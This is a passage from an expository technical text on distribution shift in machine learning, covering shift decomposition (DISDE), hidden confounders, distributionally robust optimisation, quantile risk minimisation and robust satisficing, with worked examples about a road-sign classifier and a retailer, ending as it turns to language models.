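If a model makes errors on 12% of target cases and the best possible model makes errors on 10%, the relative regret is 20%. Relative regret helps distinguish a bad model from a hard target, which can't be done from a loss of accuracy alone. In five common benchmarks, Liu and colleagues trained on the largest demographic group, tested on the smallest, and found little regret. A method can therefore look robust on these benchmarks without being tested on a strong Y|X-shift.

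### Dividing a loss of accuracy between its causes

The percentages come from a method called DISDE, short for distribution shift decomposition, which Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) introduced in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. To measure the effect of a Y|X-shift, one has to compare the model's loss on the same inputs in the source and the target. This is possible only for inputs that occur in both. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of an input in the source and the target, DISDE makes the comparison on a shared distribution $S$ with density

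$$s(x)\ \propto\ \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

This is high only where both densities are high. Suppose the sign company tests its classifier in a snowy foreign country, where some signs have different meanings. The different meanings add five points to the error rate on sunny and shaded pictures.

| | Sunny | Shaded | Snowy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source pictures | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Share of target pictures | 25% | 25% | 50% |
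| Share of the shared distribution | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Error rate in the source | 4% | 20% | unknown |
| Error rate in the target | 9% | 25% | 45% |

The error rate rises from 8% in the source to 31% in the target. DISDE explains the 23 points by changing one thing at a time:

1. Keep the source labels but move from the source inputs to the shared ones. The error rises from 8% to 10.4%, because shaded pictures become more common. Retraining with more weight on shaded source pictures may help.
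2. Keep the shared inputs but switch to the target labels. The error rises to 15.4%. These 5 points are the effect of the Y|X-shift, and the company probably needs new labels or another input variable.
3. Keep the target labels but move from the shared inputs to the target ones. The error rises to 31%, because snowy pictures appear. The company needs labelled pictures of snowy signs.

In symbols, with $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ for the expected loss on input $x$ under the source and target labels, the sum is

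$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

Cai and colleagues avoid estimating the densities directly by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of each, they weight every source example in proportion to its estimated probability of being from the target, and every target example in proportion to its estimated probability of being from the source. In the sign example, a sunny picture has a 25% chance of being from the target and a shaded one 50%, which gives the 60% and 40% in the table.

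Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts whose cause they knew. When they trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on people of all ages, DISDE attributed the drop in performance to new inputs. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young ones, DISDE attributed a substantial part of the drop to familiar inputs that had become more common. Other reasonable definitions of the shared distribution led to similar conclusions.

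The division between X-shift and Y|X-shift is still partly a convention. Some snowy signs in the example also have a foreign meaning, but DISDE attributes their errors to X-shift because the company has no snowy source pictures to compare them with. DISDE can therefore understate the Y|X-shift when the target contains many new inputs.

### Missing variables

For the income model, DISDE attributed about 9 of the 10.3 points lost in Puerto Rico to Y|X-shift. To find the people whose incomes differed most between the two places, Liu and colleagues trained one model on each place, using the shared distribution, and fitted a small decision tree to the difference between their predictions. The difference was largest for college-educated people in management, business and education.

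Namkoong points out that these jobs require language skills, that the official languages differ, and that the California model had no information about language. Adding language variables to the California data improved the model's performance in Puerto Rico. He describes a similar case in which a model predicted employment without using education. In Cai and colleagues' paper, the employment model's accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland.

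A single missing variable can produce a Y|X-shift. Suppose that, among managers with a degree, 60% of fluent English speakers earn more than $50,000, and 30% of the others do. If 90% of these managers are fluent in California and 20% in Puerto Rico, the share earning more than $50,000 is 57% in California and 36% in Puerto Rico. For a model without the language variable, this difference is a large Y|X-shift. If the variable is included, the relation between fluency and income is the same in both places, and only the proportion of fluent speakers changes. The model can learn that relation from California alone, provided enough managers there are not fluent.

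In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that many real shifts result from hidden confounders, which are unmeasured variables that affect both inputs and labels. If the distribution of a hidden confounder $U$ changes, $P(X)$, $P(Y)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ can all change together, even though $P(X,Y\mid U)$ stays the same. They report that such confounding is common in real tabular benchmarks.

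This is a problem for methods that search for one stable relation across environments. Suppose income rises by $2,000 per year of schooling within each of two regions. People in one region average 10 years of schooling and $40,000 in income, while people in the other average 14 years and $32,000. A single line through all the data may slope downwards because of the difference between regions. In a simulated example of this kind, Reddy and colleagues found that ordinary regression, IRM, V-REx and group DRO all learned the wrong direction. The model learned the right direction when it was given summaries of each environment, such as the average of $X$, and its predictions improved further when a variable related to the confounder was added.

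Reddy and colleagues use this to explain an earlier result on 16 tabular datasets, where models with all the available variables did better on the target than models with only the causal ones. A variable that does not cause the label can still carry information about a confounder. Keeping only causal inputs is therefore risky when important variables are missing.

### Why robust training did not help

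A distance ball can contain the change in managers' incomes and still be a poor set to train against. If every group in the data shifts from 57% to 36%, the $\chi^2$-divergence is 0.09, so a ball of that radius contains the shift. The ball also contains a shift from 57% to 78%, which is equally far in the other direction. It also contains shifts that raise the percentage for some groups and lower it for others, including the combination that does the most harm.

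Namkoong found that the worst-case distribution a DRO model derived from California data did not match the real target states. In another test, he trained tree-based models on the worst-case distribution from a KL ball, which improved accuracy on the worst of 50 target states but greatly reduced accuracy across the states. A user who expects a typical state should not accept that loss, though one who cares only about the worst state might.

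He also analysed about 10,000 DRO models to see which choices affected target accuracy. The type of model mattered most, with the use of trees making far more difference than changes to the uncertainty set, and the effect of a particular set was inconsistent across tasks. Choosing among the usual sets made little reliable difference, as one would expect if none of them resembled the shifts. The comparison therefore does not show that the set is unimportant in principle.

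A narrower set may do better. For the move from Nebraska to Louisiana, the relation between income and insurance changed the most, so Namkoong tried sets in which only selected variables and the label could shift. Performance varied a lot with the choice of variables. Choosing them this way required data from Louisiana, and Duan and colleagues note that target data are often unavailable during development. In the 2023 study, even a small amount of labelled target data was very useful for validation.

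### A second set of tabular shifts

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 methods, including $\chi^2$ and CVaR balls, group DRO, IRM and V-REx, on 15 tasks from areas such as health, finance and education. They found that no method consistently beat ordinary models. Some robust methods reduced the gap between source and target accuracy, but partly by lowering source accuracy.

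The gaps varied enormously. The table gives the accuracy that the best tuned tree model lost in five of the tasks.

| Task | What changed | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student answers correctly | School | 34.5 points |
| Repayment of a home equity loan | Estimated credit risk | 22.6 points |
| Hospital readmission of diabetic patients | Source of admission | 5.9 points |
| High blood lead in children | Poverty level | 5.1 points |
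| Income | Region | 1.3 points |

The median gap over all 15 tasks was 5.1 points, even though Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a statistically significant gap. Only four tasks exceeded the 8-point threshold that Liu and colleagues used. The income tasks in the two studies are similar, yet the gap was 1.3 points for one regional shift and 10.3 for the other. A company can't get a typical shift size from either study, because the size depends so much on which places or groups the researchers paired.

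Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy in TableShift, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' result. But that correlation combines results from all 15 tasks, and an easy task tends to be easy in both source and target. Liu and colleagues compared different models on the same source-target pair. Their result is more relevant for choosing a model, because a company chooses between models for one task.

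In TableShift, source accuracy and the change in label proportions together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy. This doesn't show whether X-shifts or Y|X-shifts were responsible. The proportion of sick patients can rise because the patients are older, which is an X-shift if age is an input, or because a new disease affects people of every age, which is a Y|X-shift. Gardner and colleagues did not try to separate X-shifts from Y|X-shifts in detail. The methods they tested for handling changed label proportions did not remove the gaps between source and target accuracy.

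### Whether pictures are different

Liu and colleagues expect fewer Y|X-shifts in images and text than in tables, because an image or text usually contains what determines its label. Their results on tables are therefore weak evidence about image shifts such as dusk or snow, but better evidence about cases where that information is missing, such as road signs whose meaning depends on the country when the country isn't recorded.

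However, a model converts pixels into features before it produces its final answer, and these features can leave out information from the picture. If the sign classifier's features record colour and outline but not small digits, its final layer cannot distinguish 30 signs from 80 signs. Moving to a region with more 80 signs then changes the relation between features and labels, even though people would read each sign the same way in both regions.

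DISDE can detect whether the relationship between features and labels changes, using features instead of raw inputs. Cai and colleagues applied it to satellite images to investigate why DANN, which makes source and target features hard to tell apart, did no better than ordinary training. Matching the features of two regions does not guarantee that images with the same features have the same labels in both.

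### Measuring a shift without common inputs

DISDE can't measure a Y|X-shift on inputs that the source lacks. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual definition of this shift has the same problem. That definition averages the difference between source and target labels over the target inputs. If the source contains no snowy pictures, one could assign them any source labels without changing the source distribution, so the size of the shift is arbitrary.

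Their replacement compares nearby inputs instead of identical ones. It uses entropic optimal transport, a version of the Wasserstein distance from the earlier discussion of balls, to find a plan $\gamma^*$ that pairs source inputs with target inputs at low cost. The two shifts are then

$$S_X=W_\beta(P_X,Q_X),\qquad S_{Y\mid X}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma^*}\Big[W_1\big(P_{Y\mid x},\,Q_{Y\mid x'}\big)\Big]$$

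$W_\beta$ is the transport cost of the plan plus a penalty of strength $\beta$ that spreads out the pairing. Any positive $\beta$ makes the plan unique, so $S_{Y\mid X}$ has a definite value even if no input occurs in both distributions. $W_1$ measures how far apart the labels of two paired inputs are. If the inputs don't shift and $\beta=0$, the definition matches the usual one for numerical labels without noise.

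For a model whose output changes by at most $L_h$ per unit of input distance, their results give a bound on the target loss:

$$\text{target loss}\ \le\ \text{source loss}+L_hL'_\ell\,S_X+L_\ell\,S_{Y\mid X}$$

$L_\ell$ and $L'_\ell$ limit how fast the loss changes with the label and the model's output. Chen and Xia also provide estimators in a procedure called DataShifts. The simplest estimator of $S_X$ tends to be too high for high-dimensional data, so they correct for this bias. They tested the procedure on enzyme data, coloured digits and pictures in several artistic styles.

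The result depends heavily on how the distance between inputs is measured. With pixel distance, the plan could pair signs with different labels, so a change in light alone could be mistaken for a Y|X-shift. The uniform dimming discussed earlier moves pictures by 78 units, so if the loss can change by 0.05 per unit, the bound rises by 3.9, which makes it useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Chen and Xia allow the inputs to be learned features, which is probably necessary for photographs.

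*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) proposes a rival measure. If $Z$ records whether an example comes from the source or the target, the measure of Y|X-shift is the information that the label gives about $Z$ once the input is known. It follows from

$$I(Z;X,Y)=I(Z;X)+I(Z;Y\mid X)$$

The equation divides the total difference exactly. In tests on real data, pairs that differed only in their inputs had a measured Y|X-shift close to zero. But if every target picture shows snow and no source picture does, $Z$ can be determined from the input alone, so $I(Z;Y\mid X)$ is zero whatever the snowy signs mean. A zero can therefore mean either that the relation is stable or that the source and target share no inputs. When they share no inputs, Chen and Xia's measure is more useful, provided it uses a sensible distance.

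### Predicting the unseen part of a shift

Both measures require target labels to estimate the Y|X-shift. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) cites work by Ying Jin, Naoki Egami and Dominik Rothenhäusler, who looked for a way to predict this shift from inputs alone. They analysed 680 studies across 65 sites from two large replication projects. Adjusting for differences in the observed variables was often not enough to explain why results differed between sites, but the strength of the X-shift helped predict the strength of the remaining Y|X-shift.

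*Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2024) presents a model that may explain this. It calls a shift sparse if it changes only part of the system that generates the data, perhaps by a lot, and dense if it consists of many small random changes throughout the population.

In a simple version of a dense shift, one divides the population into $m$ equally likely small groups. Each group's probability is multiplied by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance $v$, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. For any measured or unmeasured quantity $\phi$, the change in its average is then approximately

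$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi]-\mathbb{E}_P[\phi]\ \sim\ N\big(0,\ \delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\phi)\big),\qquad \delta^2=\frac{v}{m}$$

Because $\delta$ is the same for every quantity, the observed variables indicate how far the unobserved ones are likely to have moved.

Suppose the retailer wants to predict how much customers in a new region will spend. After allowing for sampling error, the averages of four unrelated variables there differ from those in the old region by 0.16, −0.08, 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations. The root mean square of these differences, 0.1, is an estimate of $\delta$. If the model's errors in the old region have a standard deviation of $500, the Y|X-shift should typically move the average error by about $50, in an unknown direction.

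This prediction depends on the shift being dense. When the retailer introduced "buy one, get two free", it deliberately changed one part of the system. Customers' ages or addresses could have stayed the same while the meaning of a discount changed. Pictures of foreign signs may also look just like pictures of domestic ones. In both cases, it would be wrong to predict a small Y|X-shift from a small X-shift. By contrast, the constructed shift between young and older Californians had a large X-shift but no loss from Y|X-shift.

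Jeong and Rothenhäusler offer diagnostics to check whether the random model fits. The evidence from repeated studies favours this model because the sites were trying to do the same thing. A company expanding into a country with different laws has less reason to expect only small random changes.

### From a measured shift to a training radius

Under the random-shift model, a radius follows from a short calculation. For small radii, training against a $\chi^2$ ball of radius $\rho$ allows the mean loss to rise by $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations. If $\delta$ is known, a random shift raises the mean loss of a fixed model by less than $2\delta$ standard deviations about 98% of the time. Setting the two equal gives

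$$\rho=2\delta^2$$

For $\delta=0.1$, the radius is 0.02. The radius of 0.5 in the earlier shaded-sign example corresponds to $\delta=0.5$, where the averages of observed variables typically move by half a standard deviation. The target distribution may lie outside the smaller ball, because the calculation limits only the change in the mean loss of a model chosen in advance.

Four variables are too few for a precise answer. If their shifts are independent and normally distributed, the 95% interval for $\delta$ runs from about 0.06 to 0.29, which gives radii between 0.007 and 0.17. More variables would narrow the interval, as long as they don't all measure nearly the same thing. The retailer also needs data about customers in the new region, but not about how much they will spend. Until it has this data, it can only use values of $\delta$ from past pairs of regions and assume that the next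 shift will be similar in size.

The radius of a Wasserstein ball could also come from past pairs. A company with labelled data from five regions can estimate $S_X$ and $S_{Y\mid X}$ for all ten pairs and choose limits that cover most of them. The ten pairs are not independent, because one unusual region affects four of them. For the next region, the company can update $S_X$ with unlabelled pictures, but it needs labels to update $S_{Y\mid X}$.

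DISDE is harder to convert into a radius because it measures one model's loss instead of the distance between distributions. If some errors become more common and others become rarer, the average loss can stay the same despite a large shift. DISDE can still help choose the kind of uncertainty set. A reweighting ball is reasonable if past losses came mainly from familiar inputs becoming more common. If they came mainly from new inputs, transformations or more data are needed.

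Records of past shifts are scarce. *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications* (2023), an earlier study of pairs of experiments, came with a public repository of 11 sets of repeated studies that include data on individual participants. A company that keeps labelled samples from every region, season and camera it has used would have a better basis for choosing its radius than most published benchmarks could provide.

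## Worst case, likely case or tolerated loss

Choosing a suitable radius for the set does not determine how to train on it. Researchers disagree about whether training should use only the worst member of the set, as the min-max objectives in the earlier sections do.

Training against the worst shift in the set doesn't require knowing how likely each shift is, because the guarantee covers every one, however often it happens. A company that has never operated in winter can't say how often snow will cover a sign, but it may be able to say how much snow the classifier has to handle.

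The argument against training for the worst case is that weather is not chosen to do a classifier the most harm, and one implausible member of the set of shifts can dominate training, as in the earlier example of a generator that produces a few unreadable signs. No classifier can do better than guess on those signs, so once its loss on the legible signs is below the loss from guessing, lowering it further does not improve the worst case.

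### Ten regions and three classifiers

Suppose the company has tested three classifiers in ten regions. Region 9 has heavy snow, and in region 10 ice also forms on the camera lens. The table gives error rates.

| Region | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| 6 | 3% | 6% | 11% |
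| 7 | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| 8 | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| 9 (snow) | 16% | 7% | 12% |
| 10 (snow and ice) | 18% | 30% | 12% |
| **Mean** | **5.4%** | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| **90% quantile** | 16% | **7%** | 12% |
| **Maximum** | 18% | 30% | **12%** |

The 90% quantile is the lowest error rate that at least nine of the ten regions do not exceed. A has the lowest mean error rate, B has the lowest 90% quantile, and C has the lowest maximum, which is the quantity group DRO would minimize.

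C lowers the worst error rate from 18% to 12%, but it makes twice as many errors as A on average. That is worth it if an error rate above 12% is unacceptable in any region, but not if regions like 9 and 10 are rare. B is the best choice only if the company can accept failure in region 10, because the quantile would stay at 7% even if B misread every sign there.

### A norm between the mean and the maximum

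Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, argue that people probably want something between the two extremes. They draw changes $\delta$ from a distribution $\mu$ and minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)^q\big]\big)^{1/q}\Big]$$

Setting $q=1$ gives the average loss over random changes, and the value approaches the maximum loss as $q$ grows. If a picture has a loss of 10 under 1% of the changes and 0.1 under the rest, the value is 0.2 for $q=1$, 1.0 for $q=2$, 3.2 for $q=4$ and 6.3 for $q=10$.

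For the ten regions, the same formula selects classifier A when $q$ is at most 3 and C when $q$ is at least 4. It never selects B, because B's 30% error rate in one region counts heavily at every $q$. A norm gives rare failures less influence than the maximum does, but doesn't remove their influence entirely.

The norm is also hard to compute. When $q$ is large, its value depends mostly on changes with a high loss, which random draws often miss. In the example, 100 draws have a 37% chance of including none of the harmful changes. Rice and colleagues instead draw a sequence of changes, increasingly favouring those with high losses, and take the geometric mean of the losses. This gave much better estimates than random sampling, but it requires many gradient steps for each picture, so it suits evaluation better than training.

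### Ignoring a small share of changes

It is also unclear what a given $q$ promises to a user. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, make this criticism and propose a setting with a direct meaning, the share $\rho$ of changes that the classifier may get wrong. For each picture, they replace the maximum with

$$u_\rho=\min\big\{u\ :\ \Pr_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)>u\big]\le\rho\big\}$$

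In the example above, $u_\rho$ is 0.1 if $\rho$ is 1% and 10 if $\rho$ is 0.5%. They argue that a few rare events cause most of the downside of worst-case training.

Because $u_\rho$ is difficult to minimize, their algorithm minimizes an upper bound, the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of changes. This is the CVaR from the discussion of f-divergence balls, applied to versions of one picture instead of to the whole dataset. Training on this average also penalizes failures that are too rare to affect $u_\rho$. With $\rho=5\%$, for example, the harmful 1% of changes leaves $u_\rho$ at 0.1 but raises the average over the worst 5% to about 2.1.

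They tested the method on CIFAR10, changing each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The last column gives the share of pictures that the network classified correctly under at least 99% of random changes.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Under attack | At least 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
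| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

The probabilistic method did best on the measure it trained for and lost almost no ordinary accuracy, but it gave no protection against an attacker. This lack of protection would be acceptable for natural shifts if the random changes resembled them, but each pixel value changed independently, which resembles camera noise at most.

A theoretical result in the same paper helps explain why this robustness reduced accuracy so little. For two normally distributed classes, the error added by tolerating any fixed positive share of failures shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values, but the added error does not vanish if no failures are tolerated. A random change in many dimensions barely moves a picture in any particular direction. For a photograph with 150,528 values, only about 1/388 of the change's length is typically in the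 direction that would most mislead a linear classifier. Real snow changes neighbouring pixels together and may be much harder to withstand. Robey, Chamon and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

### A quantile over environments

Quantile risk minimization applies a similar idea to whole environments, which suits natural shifts better. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, assume that the training and target environments are independent draws from one distribution $\mathcal{E}$ over environments. They minimize the risk that the model stays at or below with probability $\alpha$:

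$$\min_\theta\ \min\big\{t\ :\ \Pr_{e\sim\mathcal{E}}\big[R_e(\theta)\le t\big]\ge\alpha\big\}$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, this is the 90% quantile in the table. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the worst case, apart from environments with probability zero.

A few environments give only a rough estimate of a quantile. Even if the company had drawn its ten regions at random and fixed its classifier beforehand, the error rate in the next region would exceed the ninth-lowest of the ten about 18% of the time, since the new region is equally likely to take any of eleven ranks and would exceed that value in the top two.

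Eastwood and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to the observed risks, with a tail that extends beyond the highest one. The choice of curve can change the result. If the company fits a normal curve, the 90% quantile is the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations, which gives 13.3% for A, 17.9% for B and 11.8% for C, so the company now chooses C instead of B. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the standard deviation gets more weight, so training pushes the risks towards equality, much as V-REx does.

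Their most useful experiment had many environments. Models were trained to identify animals in pictures from 243 automatic cameras and tested on pictures from 48 others. The table gives the average loss per camera.

| Training | Mean over cameras | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
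| Quantile, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Group DRO, which minimizes the worst loss over the training cameras, did worse than ordinary training even on the worst test camera. Quantile training also improved the mean, which does not follow from its objective. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be too few, or that the test cameras were not drawn from the same distribution as the training cameras.

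On a second dataset, of molecules, ordinary training had the lowest mean loss, at 0.051. Quantile training with $\alpha=0.99$ raised it to 0.053 but cut the worst loss from 16.04 to 7.16. (The published quantiles for group DRO on the molecules are identical to those for the cameras, probably because of a copying error, so only the comparison with ordinary training is usable.)

### Fixing an acceptable loss

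Robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou introduced in 2023, needs neither a radius nor a distribution over shifts. The user chooses an acceptable loss $\tau$ for the source, and training limits how fast the loss can rise above it as the target moves away:

$$\min_{\theta,\,k\ge0}\ k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[L]\le\tau+k\,D(Q,P)\ \text{ for every } Q$$

The smallest possible $k$ is the fragility, written $k_\tau$. Raising $\tau$ reduces performance on the source somewhat but usually lowers the fragility.

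Suppose one classifier has a loss of 0.10 on the source distribution, rising by 0.05 per unit of distance, and another has a loss of 0.14, rising by 0.02. If no target is more than 10 units away and $\tau=0.15$, their fragilities are 0.045 and 0.019, so satisficing selects the second. If $\tau=0.12$, the second classifier's loss on the source distribution is already too high, and satisficing selects the first. A manager may find an acceptable loss easier to state than a radius. But the second classifier is better only for shifts of more than 1.3 units, and $\tau$ does not show whether such shifts will occur. Satisficing also has the problems of whatever distance it uses.

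*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) uses satisficing to weight the predictions of eight language models. Its adversary changes only the label proportions, and KL divergence measures the size of the change. On online comments labelled for toxicity, accuracy for the worst demographic group was 56.8% with ordinary weighting, 57.7% with group DRO and 59.7% with satisficing. On news headlines from later years, the same three methods had worst-year accuracies of 76.8%, 75.6% and 77.2%.

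An earlier satisficing method in the same comparison scored 56.3% and 76.7%, slightly below ordinary weighting, so the objective alone does not explain these gains. On film reviews, raising $\tau$ improved accuracy when every test review came from the hardest class, up to a peak near $\tau=0.9$, but lowered accuracy when there was no shift. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing (2024)* reports simulations in which satisficing was less sensitive to its setting than DRO.

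### Bounds on the loss after a shift

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compared ERM, DRO and satisficing by their excess loss on the target, meaning the loss above the lowest that any allowed model could achieve there. Let $W$ be the Wasserstein distance between source and target, and let $K$ be the most that any allowed model's loss can change per unit of distance. Each upper bound contains a term for the shift and a term for the cost of robustness:

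| Method | Term for the shift | Cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | $K\,W$ | None |
| DRO with radius $r$ | $K\max(W-r,\,0)$ | Rise in the best source model's loss from the source to the worst distribution in the ball |
| Satisficing | $k_\tau\,W$ | $\tau$ minus the lowest achievable training loss |

All three bounds also include the difference between the lowest achievable losses on source and target, and a sampling error that shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. The DRO term measures coverage, since it is zero once the ball contains the target. Satisficing keeps the full distance but multiplies it by $k_\tau$, which never exceeds $K$.

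The paper illustrates these terms with a small example in which the model is a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and its loss is $|1-xz|$. In the source, $z$ is always 1, so ERM gives $x=1$, as does DRO with any radius below 1. Satisficing with an allowance of 0.6 gives $x=0.4$. The bounds below use a DRO radius of 0.5 and leave out the difference in achievable losses.

| Value of $z$ in the target | Loss, ERM and DRO | DRO bound | Loss, satisficing | Satisficing bound |
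|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Satisficing helps with the large shifts and hurts with the small ones. What DRO loses through robustness cancels everything it gains from coverage, so its bound is never below ERM's. The row for $z=3$ also shows how loose an upper bound can be, so a method with a smaller upper bound does not necessarily have a smaller loss.

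The bounds assume that the data and the loss are bounded, that $K$ is finite, and that training finds the exact optimum. For photographs compared by pixel distance, $K\,W$ would often be too large to be useful, as with the dimmed pictures earlier.

### Known size or known direction

Neither DRO nor satisficing is better in general, so Li, Mao and colleagues compared them for cases where the user knows something about the shift. They also assumed that the source has a single best model and that the loss grows at least quadratically with distance from it. Neural networks usually violate this assumption, since swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the loss.

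Suppose first that the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, as with the random-shift model in the previous section. Setting the DRO radius to the known size makes DRO's shift term zero. For satisficing, Li, Mao and colleagues set $\tau$ to the worst loss of the ERM model within the same ball. The robustness terms in the two bounds are then nearly equal, but satisficing still has a shift term of $k_\tau W$, so DRO has the better bound.

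If the user knows the direction but has to guess the size, the result depends on the guess. The sign company might know that winter makes pictures darker without knowing by how much. DRO takes its radius from the guessed target, and satisficing takes $\tau$ from the ERM model's loss there. Satisficing has the lower cost of robustness, apart from sampling error, because it considers only the guessed target while DRO guards against every direction. It also has the lower shift term if the guess is far enough below the truth, specifically if

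$$\frac{\text{guessed distance}}{\text{true distance}}\le1-\frac{k_\tau}{K}$$

With $k_\tau=0.4$ and $K=1$, this means a guess of at most 60% of the true distance. If the guess is correct or too high, DRO has the lower shift term but satisficing has the lower cost, so the comparison is undecided. If the known direction is the most harmful one, the bounds favour DRO unless the guess is much too low.

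Li, Mao and colleagues tested these predictions on a shop that orders two products. Each unsold item costs 1, and each shortage costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. When the methods were given only the size of the change in demand, DRO generally had lower losses than satisficing over 500 random directions. Satisficing also generally did worse than ERM, and the gap grew with larger shifts. When demand rose mainly for the second product and the guess was much too low, both robust methods could beat ERM, and satisficing could beat DRO. When demand rose mainly for the first product, satisficing quickly got worse as the guess increased, because it protected the wrong product.

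In a second simulation, ten stores ordered stock in advance and could place emergency orders at 30 per item. When the guessed rise in demand was much too low, satisficing had lower total costs than DRO. When the guess was too high, DRO overstocked badly if advance orders cost 5 per item, but could do better than satisficing if they cost 20.

The shop simulation supports the bounds less than it seems to, because DRO's advantage there came from a much narrower set of distributions than the one in the theory. An unrestricted Wasserstein ball gives the same order quantity as ERM in this problem, so the simulation restricted DRO to changes in average demand. Neither simulation involved a classifier.

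### Choosing a distribution instead of a set

Norms, tolerated shares and quantiles all prevent a single implausible shift from determining the outcome, but they require a distribution over shifts. A distribution can be harder to specify than a set, because a set needs only limits.

Suppose the company trains for fog with an optical range between 200 m and 2 km, and its classifier misreads signs 50 m away whenever the range is below 250 m. If every optical range is equally likely, the classifier fails in 2.8% of cases. If every share of light reaching the camera is equally likely, it fails in 17%. Both distributions look neutral and cover the same fog, but the classifier meets a 5% tolerance only under the first. Its maximum loss is the same under both.

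It also matters whether the distribution is over pictures or days. A tolerance of 5% could allow a classifier to misread one picture in twenty every day, or every picture on one day in twenty. Probabilistic robustness, which draws a change for each picture separately, does not distinguish between these cases. A quantile of the error rate over days would, because the rate is 5% every day in the first case and 100% on some days in the second.

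Eastwood and colleagues propose sampling from the distribution instead of writing it down. A developer could choose 100 American hospitals at random, train on their data, and deploy the model in all American hospitals. The sign company could choose its training regions at random from all those it plans to serve, instead of starting with the nearest. This covers causes of failure that nobody has listed, provided they already occur in some of the regions. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that this method is expensive, that hospitals with shared funders or suppliers are not independent, and that a new hospital may differ from the existing ones.

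Records can supply the frequencies of different weather conditions, but past frequencies are little help with a change that someone decides to make. The online retailer could not have estimated from earlier months how likely it was to offer "buy one, get two free". It could have asked its managers for the largest discount they might offer, but that would have given it only a set of possible discounts, without their probabilities.

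## Describing the set for language models

The retailer's managers can list the discounts they might offer because each one is a number, but text has no such scale. Suppose the retailer answers customers' questions with a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Later customers may word their questions differently, ask about new products or write in another language. Customers in a new country may also want different answers to the same questions.

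### Small edits and full rewordings

Suppose a customer asks a shop, "Can I return this after opening it?" Replacing "after" with "before" changes only one word, but at many shops it changes the correct answer. The question "Will you take an item back once the box is unsealed?" means the same as the original but shares no words with it.

A common measure of the distance between two texts is the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. This distance is 1 for the change to "before" and 11 for the rewording. A perturbation set that includes the rewording needs a radius of 11, which also admits every sentence of up to 11 words. The grey image caused the same problem for road signs.

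The inner maximization is also harder, because PGD changes each pixel by a small step and a word such as "after" can't be changed that way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, replacing one word of the seven-word question gives about 350,000 variants, and replacing two gives more than 50 billion.

The retailer could collect pairs of questions with the same meaning and learn a perturbation set from them, as Wong and Kolter did with pictures. But the set must also preserve the label, and many tasks have no single label. If a customer rewords a request for a product description, the facts in the answer should stay the same, but the wording can vary. The main alternatives describe a set of distributions instead.

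### Mixtures of topics

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) showed in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* that adding training text on other topics can make a model worse. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A model with a perplexity of 32 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. A model trained on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, but one trained on 10% reviews and 90% news had a perplexity of 43.

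CVaR over individual sentences did not help. With $\alpha=0.2$, perplexity exceeded 80, because the hardest fifth of the sentences can consist of garbled text that resembles no real target. Oren and colleagues therefore sorted the sentences into ten topics with an automatic clustering method and let only the topic proportions change. If $p(z)$ is the share of topic $z$ in the training text, the objective is

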